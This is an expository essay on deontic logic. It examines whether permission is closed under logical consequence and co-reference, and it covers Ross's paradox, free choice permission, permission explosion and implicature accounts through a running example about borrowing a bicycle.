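# Whether permissions are closed under logical consequence and co-reference in deontic logic

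## What does it mean for permission to be closed under consequence or co-reference?

Deontic logic studies what follows from claims about obligation, permission and prohibition. Islamic thinkers in the tenth century, and Europeans before the fourteenth, saw that obligation relates to permission roughly as necessity relates to possibility. In 1951 the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built a symbolic system on this analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) treats him as the central early figure of the modern subject.

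A recurring question in deontic logic is which other permissions follow from a given one. A collection is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member, as adding two whole numbers always gives a whole number. Permission is closed under logical consequence if whatever follows logically from a permitted thing is also permitted. It is closed under co-reference if, in any true sentence about what someone may do, replacing a term with another that refers to the same thing leaves the sentence true.

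Both ideas are easier to follow with a case in hand. Ana tells Ben, "You may borrow my bicycle."

### Obligation, permission and ideal worlds

Logicians write $O$ for "it is obligatory that" and $P$ for "it is permitted that", and put these operators in front of whole sentences. If $A$ is "Ben borrows the bicycle", then $PA$ is "It is permitted that Ben borrows the bicycle". This wording is a little stilted, since Ana gave Ben permission to do something rather than commenting on a state of affairs. Von Wright's first system applied the operators to acts, as do some later logics, but applying them to sentences is more common.

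The usual practice is to take obligation as basic and define permission from it:

$$PA =_{def} \neg O \neg A$$

On this definition, something is permitted if it is not obligatory not to do it. Ben may borrow the bicycle exactly when he has no obligation to leave it alone. $A$ is forbidden when $O\neg A$ holds. "Obligatory" here has to mean "must" rather than "ought", because "You can skip the meeting, although you ought to attend" is sensible advice but would be a contradiction if permission were defined using "ought".

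Standard deontic logic adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- $O(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (OA \rightarrow OB)$. If it is obligatory that $B$ is true if $A$ is, and $A$ is obligatory, then so is $B$.
- $OA \rightarrow \neg O \neg A$. Obligations do not conflict, and whatever is obligatory is also permitted.
- If $A$ is a theorem, so is $OA$. Logical truths count as obligatory. Few people defend this rule for its own sake; it is there mostly because it makes the system a well-behaved relative of the logics of necessity.

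Standard deontic logic interprets formulas using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory at the original world happens. The only condition on this set is that it contains at least one world. $A$ is obligatory if it is true in all the ideal worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one of them, and forbidden if it is true in none.

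The word "ideal" is customary but not very good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* caution that it "is not innocent", and point out that the semantics only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable. A world in which Ben borrows the bicycle and returns it muddy can be as "ideal" as any other, provided he breaks no obligation in it.

### Upward and downward closure

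Upward closure is the principle that if doing $A$ entails doing $B$, then permission to do $A$ yields permission to do $B$. Standard deontic logic has it, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose $A$ is permitted. Then $A$ is true in some ideal world.
2. $A$ entails $B$, so $B$ is true in that world as well. So $B$ is permitted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same result in a note without mentioning worlds. If $A$ entails $B$, then not-$B$ entails not-$A$. Obligation is upward closed in this logic (a property also known as inheritance), so $O\neg B$ yields $O\neg A$. By contraposition, $\neg O\neg A$ yields $\neg O\neg B$, which by definition is the step from $PA$ to $PB$. As long as permission is defined as the absence of an obligation not to, and double negations cancel, upward closure for permission and inheritance for obligation each imply the other. Stated for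 prohibition, the same principle is that if $A$ entails $B$ and $B$ is forbidden, then $A$ is forbidden. For example, if Ben must not leave town, he must not leave town on Ana's bicycle.

Under downward closure, by contrast, if doing $A$ entails doing $B$, then permission to do $B$ yields permission to do $A$. The inference goes from the general to the specific, for example from permission to borrow the bicycle to permission to borrow it on a Tuesday. The two-line proof does not work in reverse, because $A$ may be false in a world where $B$ is true.

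How strong these principles are depends on what "entails" covers. In standard deontic logic, $A$ entails $B$ only if the logic can prove "if $A$, then $B$", and it can't prove that whoever borrows a bicycle borrows a vehicle. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson, working independently in the 1950s, found a formulation that covers more entailments. Kanger's version takes a logic of necessity and adds a constant $d$, read as "all normative demands are met". Then $A$ is obligatory if, necessarily, $A$ is true whenever $d$ is, and $A$ is permitted if $A$ and $d$ can be true together. Every theorem of standard deontic logic is also a theorem here, but upward closure now holds for anything that follows from $A$ by necessity, whatever its logical form. If Ben can borrow the bicycle while all demands are met, and borrowing a bicycle is necessarily borrowing a vehicle, then he can borrow a vehicle while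 all demands are met.

### Equivalent sentences and co-referring terms

Replacement of logical equivalents is a weaker rule that lets one write either of two logically equivalent sentences, $A$ and $B$, for the other inside a permission. It follows from upward closure, since equivalent sentences entail each other, but upward closure does not follow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes neighbourhood models, which show this. Such a model has a list of sets of worlds, and $A$ is obligatory if the set of worlds where $A$ is true is on the list. Equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, so replacement holds. But the list can include a set without including every larger set that contains it, so inheritance can fail and, by the argument above, so can upward closure for permission.

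Some people doubt even replacement. "Ben borrows the bicycle" is logically equivalent to "Ben borrows the bicycle and races it, or borrows it and does not race it", but only the longer sentence mentions racing. Someone who thinks this difference could affect what Ben may do holds that permission is hyperintensional, meaning that it can depend on which of two logically or necessarily equivalent descriptions is used.

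Substitution of co-referring terms is a different sort of rule, because it operates on the parts of a sentence that name things. It cannot even be stated in standard deontic logic, where the smallest units are whole sentences. One needs a language with terms in it, such as "Ana", "the bicycle" or "the Pope". Parent and Pichler (2025), in *Extensionality vs Intensionality*, state the rule for obligation, and its counterpart for permission is

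$$t = s \rightarrow (PA \leftrightarrow PA')$$

where $A'$ is the result of putting $s$ for $t$ at one or more places in $A$. An operator that obeys the rule is referentially transparent, and one that does not is referentially opaque.

Ordinary contexts are transparent. Istanbul is Constantinople and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. Belief is the standard example of a context that seems not to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* illustrates this with Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly, has no idea that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent, and would deny that Clark Kent can fly. (Philosophers disagree about whether the substitution really fails here or only appears to.)

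Necessity raises a related difficulty, which matters more for deontic logic because deontic logic also uses possible worlds. On Saul Kripke's widely accepted account, a proper name picks out the same object in every possible world, whereas a description like "the most valuable thing in the house" picks out whatever fits it in each world. That may be Ana's bicycle in the actual world and her piano in another, including an ideal one. A permission containing the description could therefore be about the object that is in fact most valuable, or about whatever is most valuable in the ideal world under consideration. Parent and Pichler adopt the first reading when they defend substitution, and they regard some apparent counterexamples as shifts from one reading to the other.

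The substitution relies on the fact that the bicycle is the most valuable thing in the house, which is not a matter of logical consequence. Accepting upward closure while rejecting substitution, or the reverse, is therefore not in itself contradictory.

### Weak and strong permission

So far, permission has meant the absence of a prohibition. This is weak permission, and for many purposes we need a stronger notion. Ana has never said anything to Ben about ringing the bicycle's bell, so if nobody else has forbidden it, he has weak permission to ring it. His permission to borrow the bicycle seems to be something more, because Ana gave it to him. A strong permission is one that does not consist merely in the absence of a prohibition. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) describes it as one that a permissive norm states explicitly.

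The difference shows up where nobody has made a rule. Before any law dealt with websites that store their visitors' search data, the practice was arguably neither explicitly forbidden nor explicitly permitted. Standard deontic logic does not allow for such a gap, because it treats everything as obligatory, forbidden or optional, and whatever is not forbidden as permitted. One remedy is to use two permission operators, as *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) does. It keeps the definition "not obligatory not to" for weak permission only, and adds the principle that whatever is strongly permitted is also weakly permitted.

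"Strong permission" has a second use. In some logics of action, an act is strongly permitted if every way of carrying it out leads to an acceptable result, and weakly permitted if at least one way does. Dong (2017), in *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning*, quotes a similar gloss, on which permission is "freedom to choose between all the alternatives, if any, covered by the permitted thing". An explicit permission need not be strong in this sense, since Ana can expressly permit Ben to borrow the bicycle without approving every possible way of borrowing it.

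### Granting a permission and reporting one

A permission sentence is also ambiguous between granting permission and reporting it. A traffic warden who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" may be giving permission, while a passer-by who says the same words is reporting what the municipal rules already allow. Ana's sentence to Ben grants permission. If her sister later tells a neighbour "Ben may borrow the bicycle", she is reporting that permission.

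Reports of permission are true or false, but it is contested whether grants of permission are too. The dispute bears on the foundations of deontic logic because a conclusion is usually said to follow from premises if it must be true when they are. One camp holds that granting and reporting exclude each other and that deontic logic is about reports alone. Another holds that a person with the right authority can do both at once, much as an officiant's words at a wedding marry a couple and also truly describe them as married from that moment. On that view, Ana makes it true that Ben may borrow the bicycle by telling him that he may.

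The question of closure therefore divides into two. The first is which other reports must be true, given a true report of what Ben may do. The second is which permissions Ana has created by saying what she said. The question takes the second form for consent, on the view that consent is a normative power, an ability to change what others may do by an act meant to change it.

### Four tests

The Ross inference is the step from $PA$ to $P(A \vee B)$. It is named after Alf Ross, who raised the problem in 1941 about an obligation to mail a letter. For example, if Ben may borrow the bicycle, the inference concludes that he may borrow it or sell it. This is an instance of upward closure, because "Ben borrows the bicycle or sells it" follows from "Ben borrows the bicycle". If Ben then sells the bicycle, he has borrowed it or sold it. If he had permission to do that, it seems he could cite Ana's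 words in his defence.

Suppose Ana instead says, "You may borrow the bicycle or the car." The free choice principle is the step from $P(A \vee B)$ to $PA \wedge PB$, which would let Ben take whichever he likes. Taking the car entails taking the bicycle or the car, so permission passes downward here, from the disjunction to each disjunct. Without the principle, perhaps only one of the two is permitted, and Ben can't tell which from her sentence.

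The strengthening inference also runs downward, from $PA$ to $P(A \wedge B)$. For example, it would take us from "Ben may borrow the bicycle" to "Ben may borrow the bicycle and ride it in a race". Ben will ride it at some speed, along some road, for some purpose, and Ana mentioned none of these. He can't use her permission without doing something more specific than she described, so he needs to know which details he may choose. Ana needs to know this too if the bicycle comes back damaged.

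Finally, suppose that the bicycle is the most valuable thing in the house, though neither Ana nor Ben knew it. May Ben borrow the most valuable thing in the house? Upward and downward closure do not settle this, because only the description of the bicycle has changed. People often rely on permissions they learned of second-hand and in different words. Ana's note may describe the bicycle by its colour, and her insurer's form by its serial number. If co-referring terms are interchangeable, Ben only has to make sure that he takes the right object; otherwise, he also has to keep track of how Ana described it when she said yes.

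## Does permission to do one thing extend to doing that thing or another?

A command such as "Post the letter!" is neither true nor false, which is a problem for reasoning with commands if logic is about what must be true when something else is true. In the late 1930s, Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen suggested a solution. We take the sentence that describes the command as carried out ("You post the letter"), draw any conclusion from it by ordinary logic, and turn that conclusion back into a command. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross discussed this method in *Imperatives and logic* (1941). "You post the letter" entails "You post the letter or burn it", so the method lets us infer "Post the letter or burn it!" from "Post the letter!" Ross thought it obvious that we cannot make this inference.

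Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, points out that, disturbingly, someone who burns the letter has satisfied a command, although only a derived one. A single command yields infinitely many others by this method, and whatever you do, however bad, you will satisfy some of them.

### Satisfaction and validity

Ross considered two answers to the question of what it means for one command to follow from another, and he looks back on both in *Directives and Norms* (1968). The first answer is that a command is satisfied when the described act takes place, and an inference is valid if satisfying the premise guarantees satisfying the conclusion. The logic of commands then exactly mirrors ordinary logic, and the inference from "Post the letter" to "Post the letter or burn it" is valid, since whoever posts the letter has posted it or burnt it.

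On the second, a command is valid when someone is in a certain state of mind, for example when the person who issues it wants it obeyed or the person who receives it is willing to comply. Almost nothing then follows by logic alone. Even whether one person can command both that a door be closed and that it be left open is a question for psychologists. Ross concluded in 1941 that the inferences people find evident are only "pseudo-logical", and rest on a tacit assumption that the will behind the commands is consistent.

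By 1968 he thought the psychological account was a mistake, but he had not changed his mind about satisfaction. Someone who reasons from one directive to another, such as a judge, wants to know whether the second is in force. Whether obeying the first would also carry out the second is a different question, and usually a less interesting one. Vranas (2011) makes a similar distinction. You obey "Surrender!" if you surrender, while the command is binding if you have a reason to surrender. He also distinguishes two kinds of bindingness, and thinks that people disagree about some of these arguments largely because they waver between the corresponding kinds of validity.

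In the 1960s, Anthony Kenny proposed a logic that reverses the method, allowing the step from $B$ to $A$ whenever the logic of satisfaction allows the step from $A$ to $B$. He meant it for choosing plans, since if one plan would satisfy all your wishes, so would any plan that includes carrying it out. This logic blocks the letter inference. But Ross objected that it also allows the step from a plan to prevent overpopulation to a plan to kill half the population, and that it doesn't allow "Kill the conspirators; Brutus is a conspirator; so kill Brutus", the kind of inference people need when they apply a general rule to a case.

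### The derivations

The difficulty about commands does not arise in the same form for reports of obligations and permissions. The inference does. In von Wright's system of 1951 it goes like this:

1. $A$ is logically equivalent to $(A \vee B) \wedge A$.
2. So from $OA$ we get $O((A \vee B) \wedge A)$, by replacement of logical equivalents.
3. An axiom of the system says that if two things together are obligatory, each of them is. So $O(A \vee B)$.

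If you ought to post the letter, then you ought to post it or burn it. To avoid this result, one has to restrict either the replacement rule or the axiom, and neither looks obviously wrong. Danielsson (2008), in *Alf Ross igen* ("Alf Ross again"), remarks that if von Wright had shared Ross's opinion, deontic logic would probably look very different today, if it existed at all, because little of the 1951 system survives without closure under consequence. He suspects that this may be why so many people have worked so hard to show that such an odd-sounding result isn't odd.

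For permission, suppose that some way of borrowing the bicycle is not forbidden. Every way of borrowing it is a way of borrowing or selling it, so some way of borrowing or selling it is not forbidden.

Denying the conclusion means saying that Ben must neither borrow the bicycle nor sell it. But then he must not borrow it, and Ana has told him that he may. Rejecting the conclusion therefore requires giving up either the weak sense of "permitted" or one of the usual rules for obligation.

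### True but unhelpful

Von Wright called the result "odd" in 1967. By 1983 he had reinterpreted deontic logic as a set of rules for rational norm-giving, and he found the result "not in the least paradoxical". Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen had written in 1971 that it is no more paradoxical than the fact that $p \vee q$ follows from $p$. In a 2002 handbook, José Carmo and Andrew Jones call it "peculiar", while Lennart Åqvist treats it as a useful reminder of how ambiguous normative language is. Hansen, who collects these verdicts, also quotes Georg Kamp, who in 2001 counted Ross's paradox among the reasons to give up deontic logic altogether.

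The usual defence relies on the comparison with $p \vee q$. R. M. Hare pointed out in 1967 that if someone says "He has either posted the letter or burnt it", listeners assume that the speaker doesn't know which. If the speaker saw him post it, the sentence is still true but misleading, because the speaker could have said something more informative and just as short. "You ought to post the letter or burn it" could be misleading in the same way.

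Svoboda, in *A Lewisian taxonomy for deontic logic*, tests this with a game adapted from David Lewis. A Prescriber gives orders, a Doer carries them out, and a Kibitzer describes what the Doer must and may do. The Prescriber says "Walk the dog!" The Doer wasn't listening and asks the Kibitzer, who answers, "You are obliged to clean the kitchen or walk the dog." The answer is useless, but Svoboda thinks that whether it is false depends on how one reads it. It is true if it means only that doing neither would be a breach, but false if it means that the Doer may choose which to do, because the Doer has no such choice. He finds the second reading somewhat more natural, but recommends the first for a logic of reports, just as logicians accept an "if" that doesn't quite match the English word.

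Ross replied to Hare that ignorance is irrelevant, since someone who issues a command knows what she is commanding. This seems right about commands, and Svoboda agrees that the inference fails there. If the Prescriber says "Mail the letter and the postcard!" and then "Mail the letter!", the second order changes nothing. If she says "Mail the letter!" and then "Mail the letter or burn it!", she has changed her mind and could hardly complain if the Doer burnt it.

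The same test applies to Ana's words to Ben. If she says "You may borrow the bicycle and the pump", and then "You may borrow the bicycle", she adds nothing. But if she says "You may borrow the bicycle", and then "You may borrow it or sell it", she gives him a new permission. So the pragmatic defence works much better for her sister's report to the neighbour than for any permission Ana grants.

### Does the objection depend on free choice?

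People use permissions to decide what to do, and "Ben may borrow the bicycle or sell it" looks like terrible advice for Ben. Lindström (2007) develops the corresponding worry about obligation into an argument by combining closure with the principle that if someone ought to do $a$ or $b$, and does not do $a$, then he may do $b$. Together, that principle and closure take us from "He ought to post the letter" to "If he does not post it, he may burn it", which plainly doesn't follow. So we must reject one of the two principles. In *Alf Ross' paradox*, Persson discusses a variant with "ought" in place of "may" and complains that deontic logic has created a paradox out of something people express without trouble in ordinary language.

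The second principle is the weaker of the two. Suppose Ben has to return the bicycle by Friday or pay for it. If he doesn't return it, he may pay, since paying also fulfils his whole obligation. But someone who has to post a letter is already in breach if he doesn't post it, and burning it does not remedy the breach. Lindström's principle is plausible when the disjunction states the whole obligation, which a disjunction derived by the Ross inference never does.

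Ross's own explanation explicitly relies on choice. He imagines a factory where, each night, a watchman must either close the gate or turn the dog loose. If the managers trust him, they tell him to do one or the other as he sees fit. If they don't, they tell him that he has one of these two duties and will learn each evening which it is. Ross writes the first instruction as $O(A \vee B)$ and the second as $OA \vee OB$. He holds that the first is incompatible with a plain duty to close the gate because it gives the watchman a choice. He does not raise this objection to the second, which is true whenever the watchman must close the gate.

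In standard deontic logic, $P(A \vee B)$ is equivalent to $PA \vee PB$, because a disjunction is true in some ideal world exactly when one of its disjuncts is true in some ideal world. The analogous equivalence fails for obligation. So "Ben may borrow or sell the bicycle" means only that Ben may borrow it or Ben may sell it, which follows uncontroversially from his being allowed to borrow it. This gives him no defence if he sells the bicycle, because the permitted way of borrowing or selling it may not be the one he chose.

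The same problem can arise without the word "or". Svoboda mentions the order "Stay in Dublin until you finish your exams!" followed by "Stay in Ireland until you finish your exams!", and leaves open whether the second order loosens the first. If Ben tells a neighbour that Ana lets him borrow a vehicle, the neighbour may well hand over the keys to Ana's car. A general description suggests that any instance of it will do, and a disjunction is one kind of general description.

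If the objection is that a permission ought to tell you which acts are all right, then it applies to weak permission across the board. "Ben may borrow the bicycle", read weakly, is true even if he may borrow it only on Sundays. On the strong reading, which requires every way of doing the act to be acceptable, the Ross inference really does fail, since selling is an unacceptable way of borrowing or selling. But the premise has changed its meaning too. And Svoboda shows that a free-choice reading of disjunctive permissions is expensive. Suppose the Doer may wear socks or not, as he pleases. "He wears socks or he doesn't" is logically equivalent to "He kills the neighbours or he doesn't", so by replacement he may kill the neighbours or not, as he pleases. Anyone who wants the strong reading therefore has to give up replacement of logical equivalents. (Keeping the Ross inference and adding the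 free choice principle is worse still, because any permission then yields every other.)

### Upward closure without disjunctions

The case for upward closure rests on ordinary sentences. In Hansen's example, a traveller may bring a carton of cigarettes and three quarts of liquor into the United States. Upward closure lets an ex-smoker conclude that he may bring the liquor. Without it, he may have to bring cigarettes too, to be sure he is complying. Stated for prohibitions, the same rule lets us infer from a ban on stealing that stealing while being a reader of Proust is also banned, an inference we could not otherwise rely on.

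Hansen also describes two ways of understanding obligation that make closure unsurprising. The first counts an act as obligatory if omitting it brings a sanction. The second, which is Kanger's, counts an act as obligatory if it is necessary for meeting all the demands in force. If posting the letter is necessary for meeting them, then posting or burning it is also necessary, though it need not be sufficient. Permission works similarly. If Ben can meet every demand while borrowing the bicycle, then he can meet every demand while borrowing or selling it, because he can do so by borrowing it.

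Some counterexamples, however, don't involve "or". In Ota Weinberger's, someone ought to keep the window closed and play the piano. Closure implies that he ought to play the piano, yet playing it with the window open might be forbidden. The distinction between necessary and sufficient seems to deal with this, since playing is necessary for doing what he ought to do but may not be sufficient. The permission version ("He may play the piano") misleads only someone who takes it to cover every way of playing.

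The Good Samaritan paradox is harder. Helping the victim of a robbery entails that there has been a robbery, so by closure, if helping is permitted, then so is the robbery. Since robbery is forbidden, helping the victim must be forbidden too. The standard answer treats the robbery as a background fact and not as part of what is permitted. Someone has been robbed, and it is permitted to help that person. This is a reasonable account of what people mean, but it shows that one can't safely put a whole sentence after "it is permitted that" and derive further permissions from it.

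### Closure in law

Lawyers have a practical reason to care whether norms are closed under implication. Lou Goble imagines a law against camping on public streets at any time. A camper caught on a Thursday night pleads that the law doesn't mention Thursdays. Closure explains why this defence is feeble, since a ban on camping at any time entails a ban on camping on Thursday. John Broome replies that the explanation is unnecessary, because the camper broke the law against camping at any time, whether or not there is a further law about Thursdays.

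Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* (2019), side with Broome. They add a second norm that permits camping on Tuesdays. With strict closure, the general ban entails a ban on Tuesday camping, which contradicts the permission. They think the safest conclusion is that Tuesday camping is not forbidden, so they reject strict closure. They suggest replacing it with a defeasible rule, one that holds unless something stronger blocks it: if $X$ is obligatory and $X$ implies $Y$, then normally $Y$ is obligatory. The Tuesday permission is more specific, so it defeats the rule on Tuesdays, but camping on Thursdays is still forbidden.

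A defender of strict closure can reply that once the Tuesday permission exists, the law in force bans camping at any time except Tuesday, and that this ban can be strictly closed. Ross noted that drafters commonly put a general rule in one section and its exceptions in another, and he treated "Take one of these pieces of cake, but don't take the larger" as a single directive with an exception built in. The two approaches give the same result for the campers, but they differ over whether exceptions belong in the content of the norms or in the rules for reasoning from them. A defeasible rule is convenient when nobody has a complete list of exceptions, but it doesn't resolve Ross's paradox. A ban on burning the letter doesn't conflict with a weakly read duty to post it or burn it, so nothing would defeat the inference to that duty.

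### Selective obligations

In his reply, Broome treats a requirement as covering only what the lawmaker laid down. Michael Slote had defended a similar idea about promises in *Selective Necessity and the Free-Will Problem* (1982). He argued that obligations to do specific things are "selective" because they typically come from undertakings to particular people to do those very things. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at three o'clock tomorrow. Meeting her entails being alive tomorrow, but you have not incurred an obligation to her to be alive. Or suppose you are obliged to return a book to one friend and to meet another. You have two obligations, but no third obligation to do both.

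Slote's broader aim was to challenge an argument that free will is incompatible with determinism. The argument assumes that whatever follows from unavoidable facts is itself unavoidable, and Slote hoped that unavoidability would turn out to be selective too. John Martin Fischer's *Power Necessity* (1986) criticises Slote's account of what such arguments presuppose, and Peter van Inwagen's *Modal Inference and the Free-Will Problem* (1991) defends them against Slote's charge that they are invalid.

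The obvious reply about obligation is that "ought" often has nothing to do with undertakings. If, all things considered, you ought to return the book and you ought to meet your friend, it is natural to conclude that you ought to do both, whether or not you owe it to anyone to do both. Slote acknowledged in a footnote that counterexamples are much harder to find for "ought".

We can similarly distinguish what someone has granted from what a person may do without breaking any rule. Ana granted Ben permission to borrow the bicycle, and "borrow it or sell it" is not a further item on the list of what she granted. But we need more than that list to determine what Ben may do. A purely selective account could forbid him to leave town without forbidding him to leave town on Ana's bicycle, even though leaving on the bicycle would still break the rule.

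## Does permission to do one of two things permit each of them?

When Ana says "You may borrow the bicycle or the car", the free choice principle lets Ben take either. Von Wright drew attention to this kind of inference in 1968, in a passage that Governatori and Rotolo quote in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* Someone who says "you may work or relax", he observed, normally gives permission to work and also permission to relax. Hans Kamp took up the puzzle in *Free Choice Permission* (1973), and linguists and logicians have argued about it ever since. Written as a law, the principle is

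$$P(A \vee B) \rightarrow (PA \wedge PB)$$

Standard deontic logic does not validate the inference from $P(A \vee B)$ to $PA \wedge PB$, because in that logic $P(A \vee B)$ is equivalent only to $PA \vee PB$. If we add this principle as an axiom, we can prove that Ben may do anything at all, even though the principle looks obviously right.

### Permission explosion

The proof uses upward closure and one application of the new axiom:

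1. $A$ entails $A \vee B$.
2. So $PA \rightarrow P(A \vee B)$, by upward closure.
3. $P(A \vee B) \rightarrow PB$, by the free choice principle.
4. So $PA \rightarrow PB$.

$B$ need not be related to $A$, so it follows that if Ben may borrow the bicycle, he may set fire to Ana's house. It also follows that he may keep the bicycle for good, and so has no obligation to return it. This is permission explosion, the first of three problems that Governatori and Rotolo distinguish. In an example they repeat, a diner's permission to order soup implies that the diner has no obligation to pay the bill.

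They also point out that the problem is not specific to standard deontic logic. The proof never uses the definition of permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, so the same result holds for a separate strong permission operator, provided that it is upward closed.

Adding the free choice principle even makes standard deontic logic inconsistent. In that logic, every logical truth is obligatory and therefore permitted. For example, "Ben borrows the bicycle or he doesn't" is a logical truth. Joining a contradiction to it with another "or" gives an equivalent sentence, so that sentence is also permitted, and by the free choice principle the contradiction is permitted too. But the logic also proves that the contradiction is not permitted, because no contradiction is true in any ideal world.

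Ross's letter already gave people a reason to doubt upward closure, so one might drop it and keep free choice. Ordinary prohibitions make this awkward. "You may not borrow the bicycle or the car" forbids Ben to borrow either of them. Suppose we write this reading into the logic, so that $\neg P(A \vee B)$ yields both $\neg PA$ and $\neg PB$. Now suppose that Ben may not borrow the car:

1. $\neg PA$, where $A$ is "Ben borrows the car".
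2. By free choice, $P(A \vee B)$ would bring $PA$ with it. So $\neg P(A \vee B)$.
3. By the ordinary reading of the prohibition, $\neg PB$.

Again $B$ can be anything, so Ben may not make himself a sandwich either. A single prohibition yields every prohibition.

This is really the first proof turned around, because the ordinary reading of the prohibition is the Ross inference in contrapositive form.

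### Equivalent descriptions

Suppose we give up upward closure all the same, and keep only replacement of logical equivalents. "Ben borrows the bicycle" is equivalent to "Ben borrows the bicycle and rides it into the river, or borrows it and doesn't ride it into the river". In symbols:

1. $A$ is equivalent to $(A \wedge B) \vee (A \wedge \neg B)$.
2. So $PA \rightarrow P((A \wedge B) \vee (A \wedge \neg B))$, by replacement.
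3. So $PA \rightarrow P(A \wedge B)$, by free choice.

This is the strengthening inference, with no restriction on what we may add. It implies that if Ben may borrow the bicycle, he may borrow it and ride it into the river. The contrapositive is just as bad, since it implies that if he may not both borrow the bicycle and ride it into the river, he may not borrow it.

Given replacement, the free choice principle is equivalent to downward closure, the claim that whoever permits a kind of act permits every act of that kind. If $A$ entails $B$, then $B$ is equivalent to $A \vee B$, so permission to do $B$ is permission to do $A \vee B$, which by free choice implies permission to do $A$. Conversely, $A$ and $B$ each entail $A \vee B$, so downward closure implies free choice.

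The second problem Governatori and Rotolo list is the one Svoboda raised with the socks and the neighbours. In their version, someone who may eat an apple or not eat it may therefore sell a house. They doubt that replacement is at fault and think the oddness comes from permitting a logical truth, since it is unclear what such a permission would be. This is a fair comment on the apple and the house, but it doesn't explain the river example, because "Ben borrows the bicycle" is not a logical truth and permitting it is not odd.

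### Doing both, and doing one after the other

The remaining problem on their list is resource sensitivity. From "You may eat an apple or a pear", we want to infer that you may eat an apple and that you may eat a pear, but not that you may eat both. Similarly, allowing a patient with stomach trouble to eat one cookie does not allow the patient to eat the whole packet.

In standard deontic logic, the separate permissions $PA$ and $PB$ don't imply $P(A \wedge B)$, because one might take the apple in one ideal world and the pear in another. The problem again comes from combining free choice with replacement. The logician's "or" is inclusive, so "apple or pear" is equivalent to "apple only, or pear only, or both". Replacement therefore makes the longer disjunction permitted, and free choice then makes "both" permitted. Governatori and Rotolo do not try to solve this problem in general, but they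 note that others have looked for a solution in theories of action and in logics that track how often one uses a premise.

They also raise an objection to the principle that would stand even if we blocked all of these derivations. Etiquette allows a dinner guest to eat or to talk, but forbids talking while eating. By free choice, the guest may eat and the guest may talk. Once she starts eating, talking is both permitted by free choice and forbidden by etiquette. She can avoid this conflict only by neither eating nor talking.

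In a similar case, an online shop lets customers whose clothes don't fit either exchange them free of charge or keep them and receive a refund of ten, but not both. Governatori and Rotolo want some form of free choice here, because other rules depend on the separate permissions. For example, customers who exchange an item under their permission to do so must send it back in the original packaging, and we can't derive that duty without the separate permission to exchange. They therefore turn to weakened versions of the principle that require checking for prohibitions first.

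One could reply that these examples depend more on time than on the meaning of "or". Before the guest has done either, she may eat and she may talk, but her permission to talk lapses while she chews. Similarly, if Ana intends Ben to take only one vehicle, his permission to take the car ends when he rides off on the bicycle. On this view, the principle holds as a claim about what is permitted before the choice. But the logics above can't express that claim, because they don't represent times.

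### Is free choice part of the meaning?

Another response is that free choice is not a law about permissions. Perhaps "Ben may borrow the bicycle or the car" literally means only that at least one of the two is permitted, and hearers infer from the speaker's choice of words that each is. The proofs would then pose no problem, since no logic of permission would need the principle.

Paul Grice introduced the general idea with the example of a letter recommending someone for a teaching post. If the letter praises only the candidate's handwriting and neat clothes, the reader concludes that he is a poor teacher, though the letter contains no criticism of him. Grice called such a conclusion an "implicature". One reason to suspect that a conclusion is an implicature is that the speaker can cancel it. Ana's sister can say "Ben may borrow the bicycle or the car, but I don't remember which" without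 seeming to contradict herself.

The prohibition "Ben may not borrow the bicycle or the car" is another reason to think that free choice is not part of the literal meaning. It rules out borrowing either one, as the weak literal meaning predicts. If free choice were part of the literal meaning, the sentence would mean only that Ben lacks the choice, and it would be true if he could borrow just the bicycle.

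Free choice also arises outside permission. "Bill may be in the kitchen or in the bathroom" conveys that he may be in either room, and "Elephants live in Asia or in Africa" conveys that some live in each. So an explanation based on what people do when they give permission will cover only some cases. Kamp's original proposal was of this kind. He suggested, roughly, that a speaker who grants permission adds to the acceptable courses of action, and that one who permits "$A$ or $B$" adds both sorts. Marty, Romoli and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Free Choice*, object that this account does not extend to reports of permission or to other senses of "may".

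Still, Kamp's idea suits Ana's own words better than its rivals do. She can't sensibly tell Ben "You may borrow the bicycle or the car, but I don't remember which", unless she is trying to recall a permission she gave earlier. A report that Ben may borrow at least one of the two can be true because of some earlier fact, but no such fact exists yet when Ana is granting the permission. So if her words literally granted permission for at least one of the two, it is hard to see which one they would have granted.

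### Computing the implicature

The standard example of a scalar implicature is "John read some of the books". A hearer notices that the speaker could have said "John read all of the books", which is more informative, and concludes that he didn't read them all. On most implicature theories, free choice arises when the hearer goes through this reasoning twice. Chemla and Bott (2014), in *Processing inferences at the semantics/pragmatics frontier*, set out a version that follows the linguist Danny Fox's theory of 2007. Suppose that Ana's sister, who knows the arrangements, says "Ben may borrow the bicycle or the car". She could have used three simpler or stronger sentences:

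- Ben may borrow the bicycle: $PA$.
- Ben may borrow the car: $PB$.
- Ben may borrow the bicycle and the car together: $P(A \wedge B)$.

All three are more informative than what the sister said. The hearer can't conclude that the first two are both false, since Ben would then have no permission at all and her sentence would be false too. The hearer also has no reason to deny one of them and not the other. The hearer therefore denies only $P(A \wedge B)$ and concludes that Ben may not take both.

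Now the hearer considers what the alternatives would themselves have conveyed. If someone had asked what Ben could borrow and the sister had answered "He may borrow the bicycle", the natural conclusion would have been that he couldn't borrow the car. So the two short alternatives, with their own implicatures included, are:

- Ben may borrow the bicycle but not the car: $PA \wedge \neg PB$.
- Ben may borrow the car but not the bicycle: $PB \wedge \neg PA$.

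These are still stronger than what she said, and this time the hearer can deny both without contradiction. Denying them means that Ben doesn't have one permission without the other. Since her sentence literally means that he has at least one, he has both.

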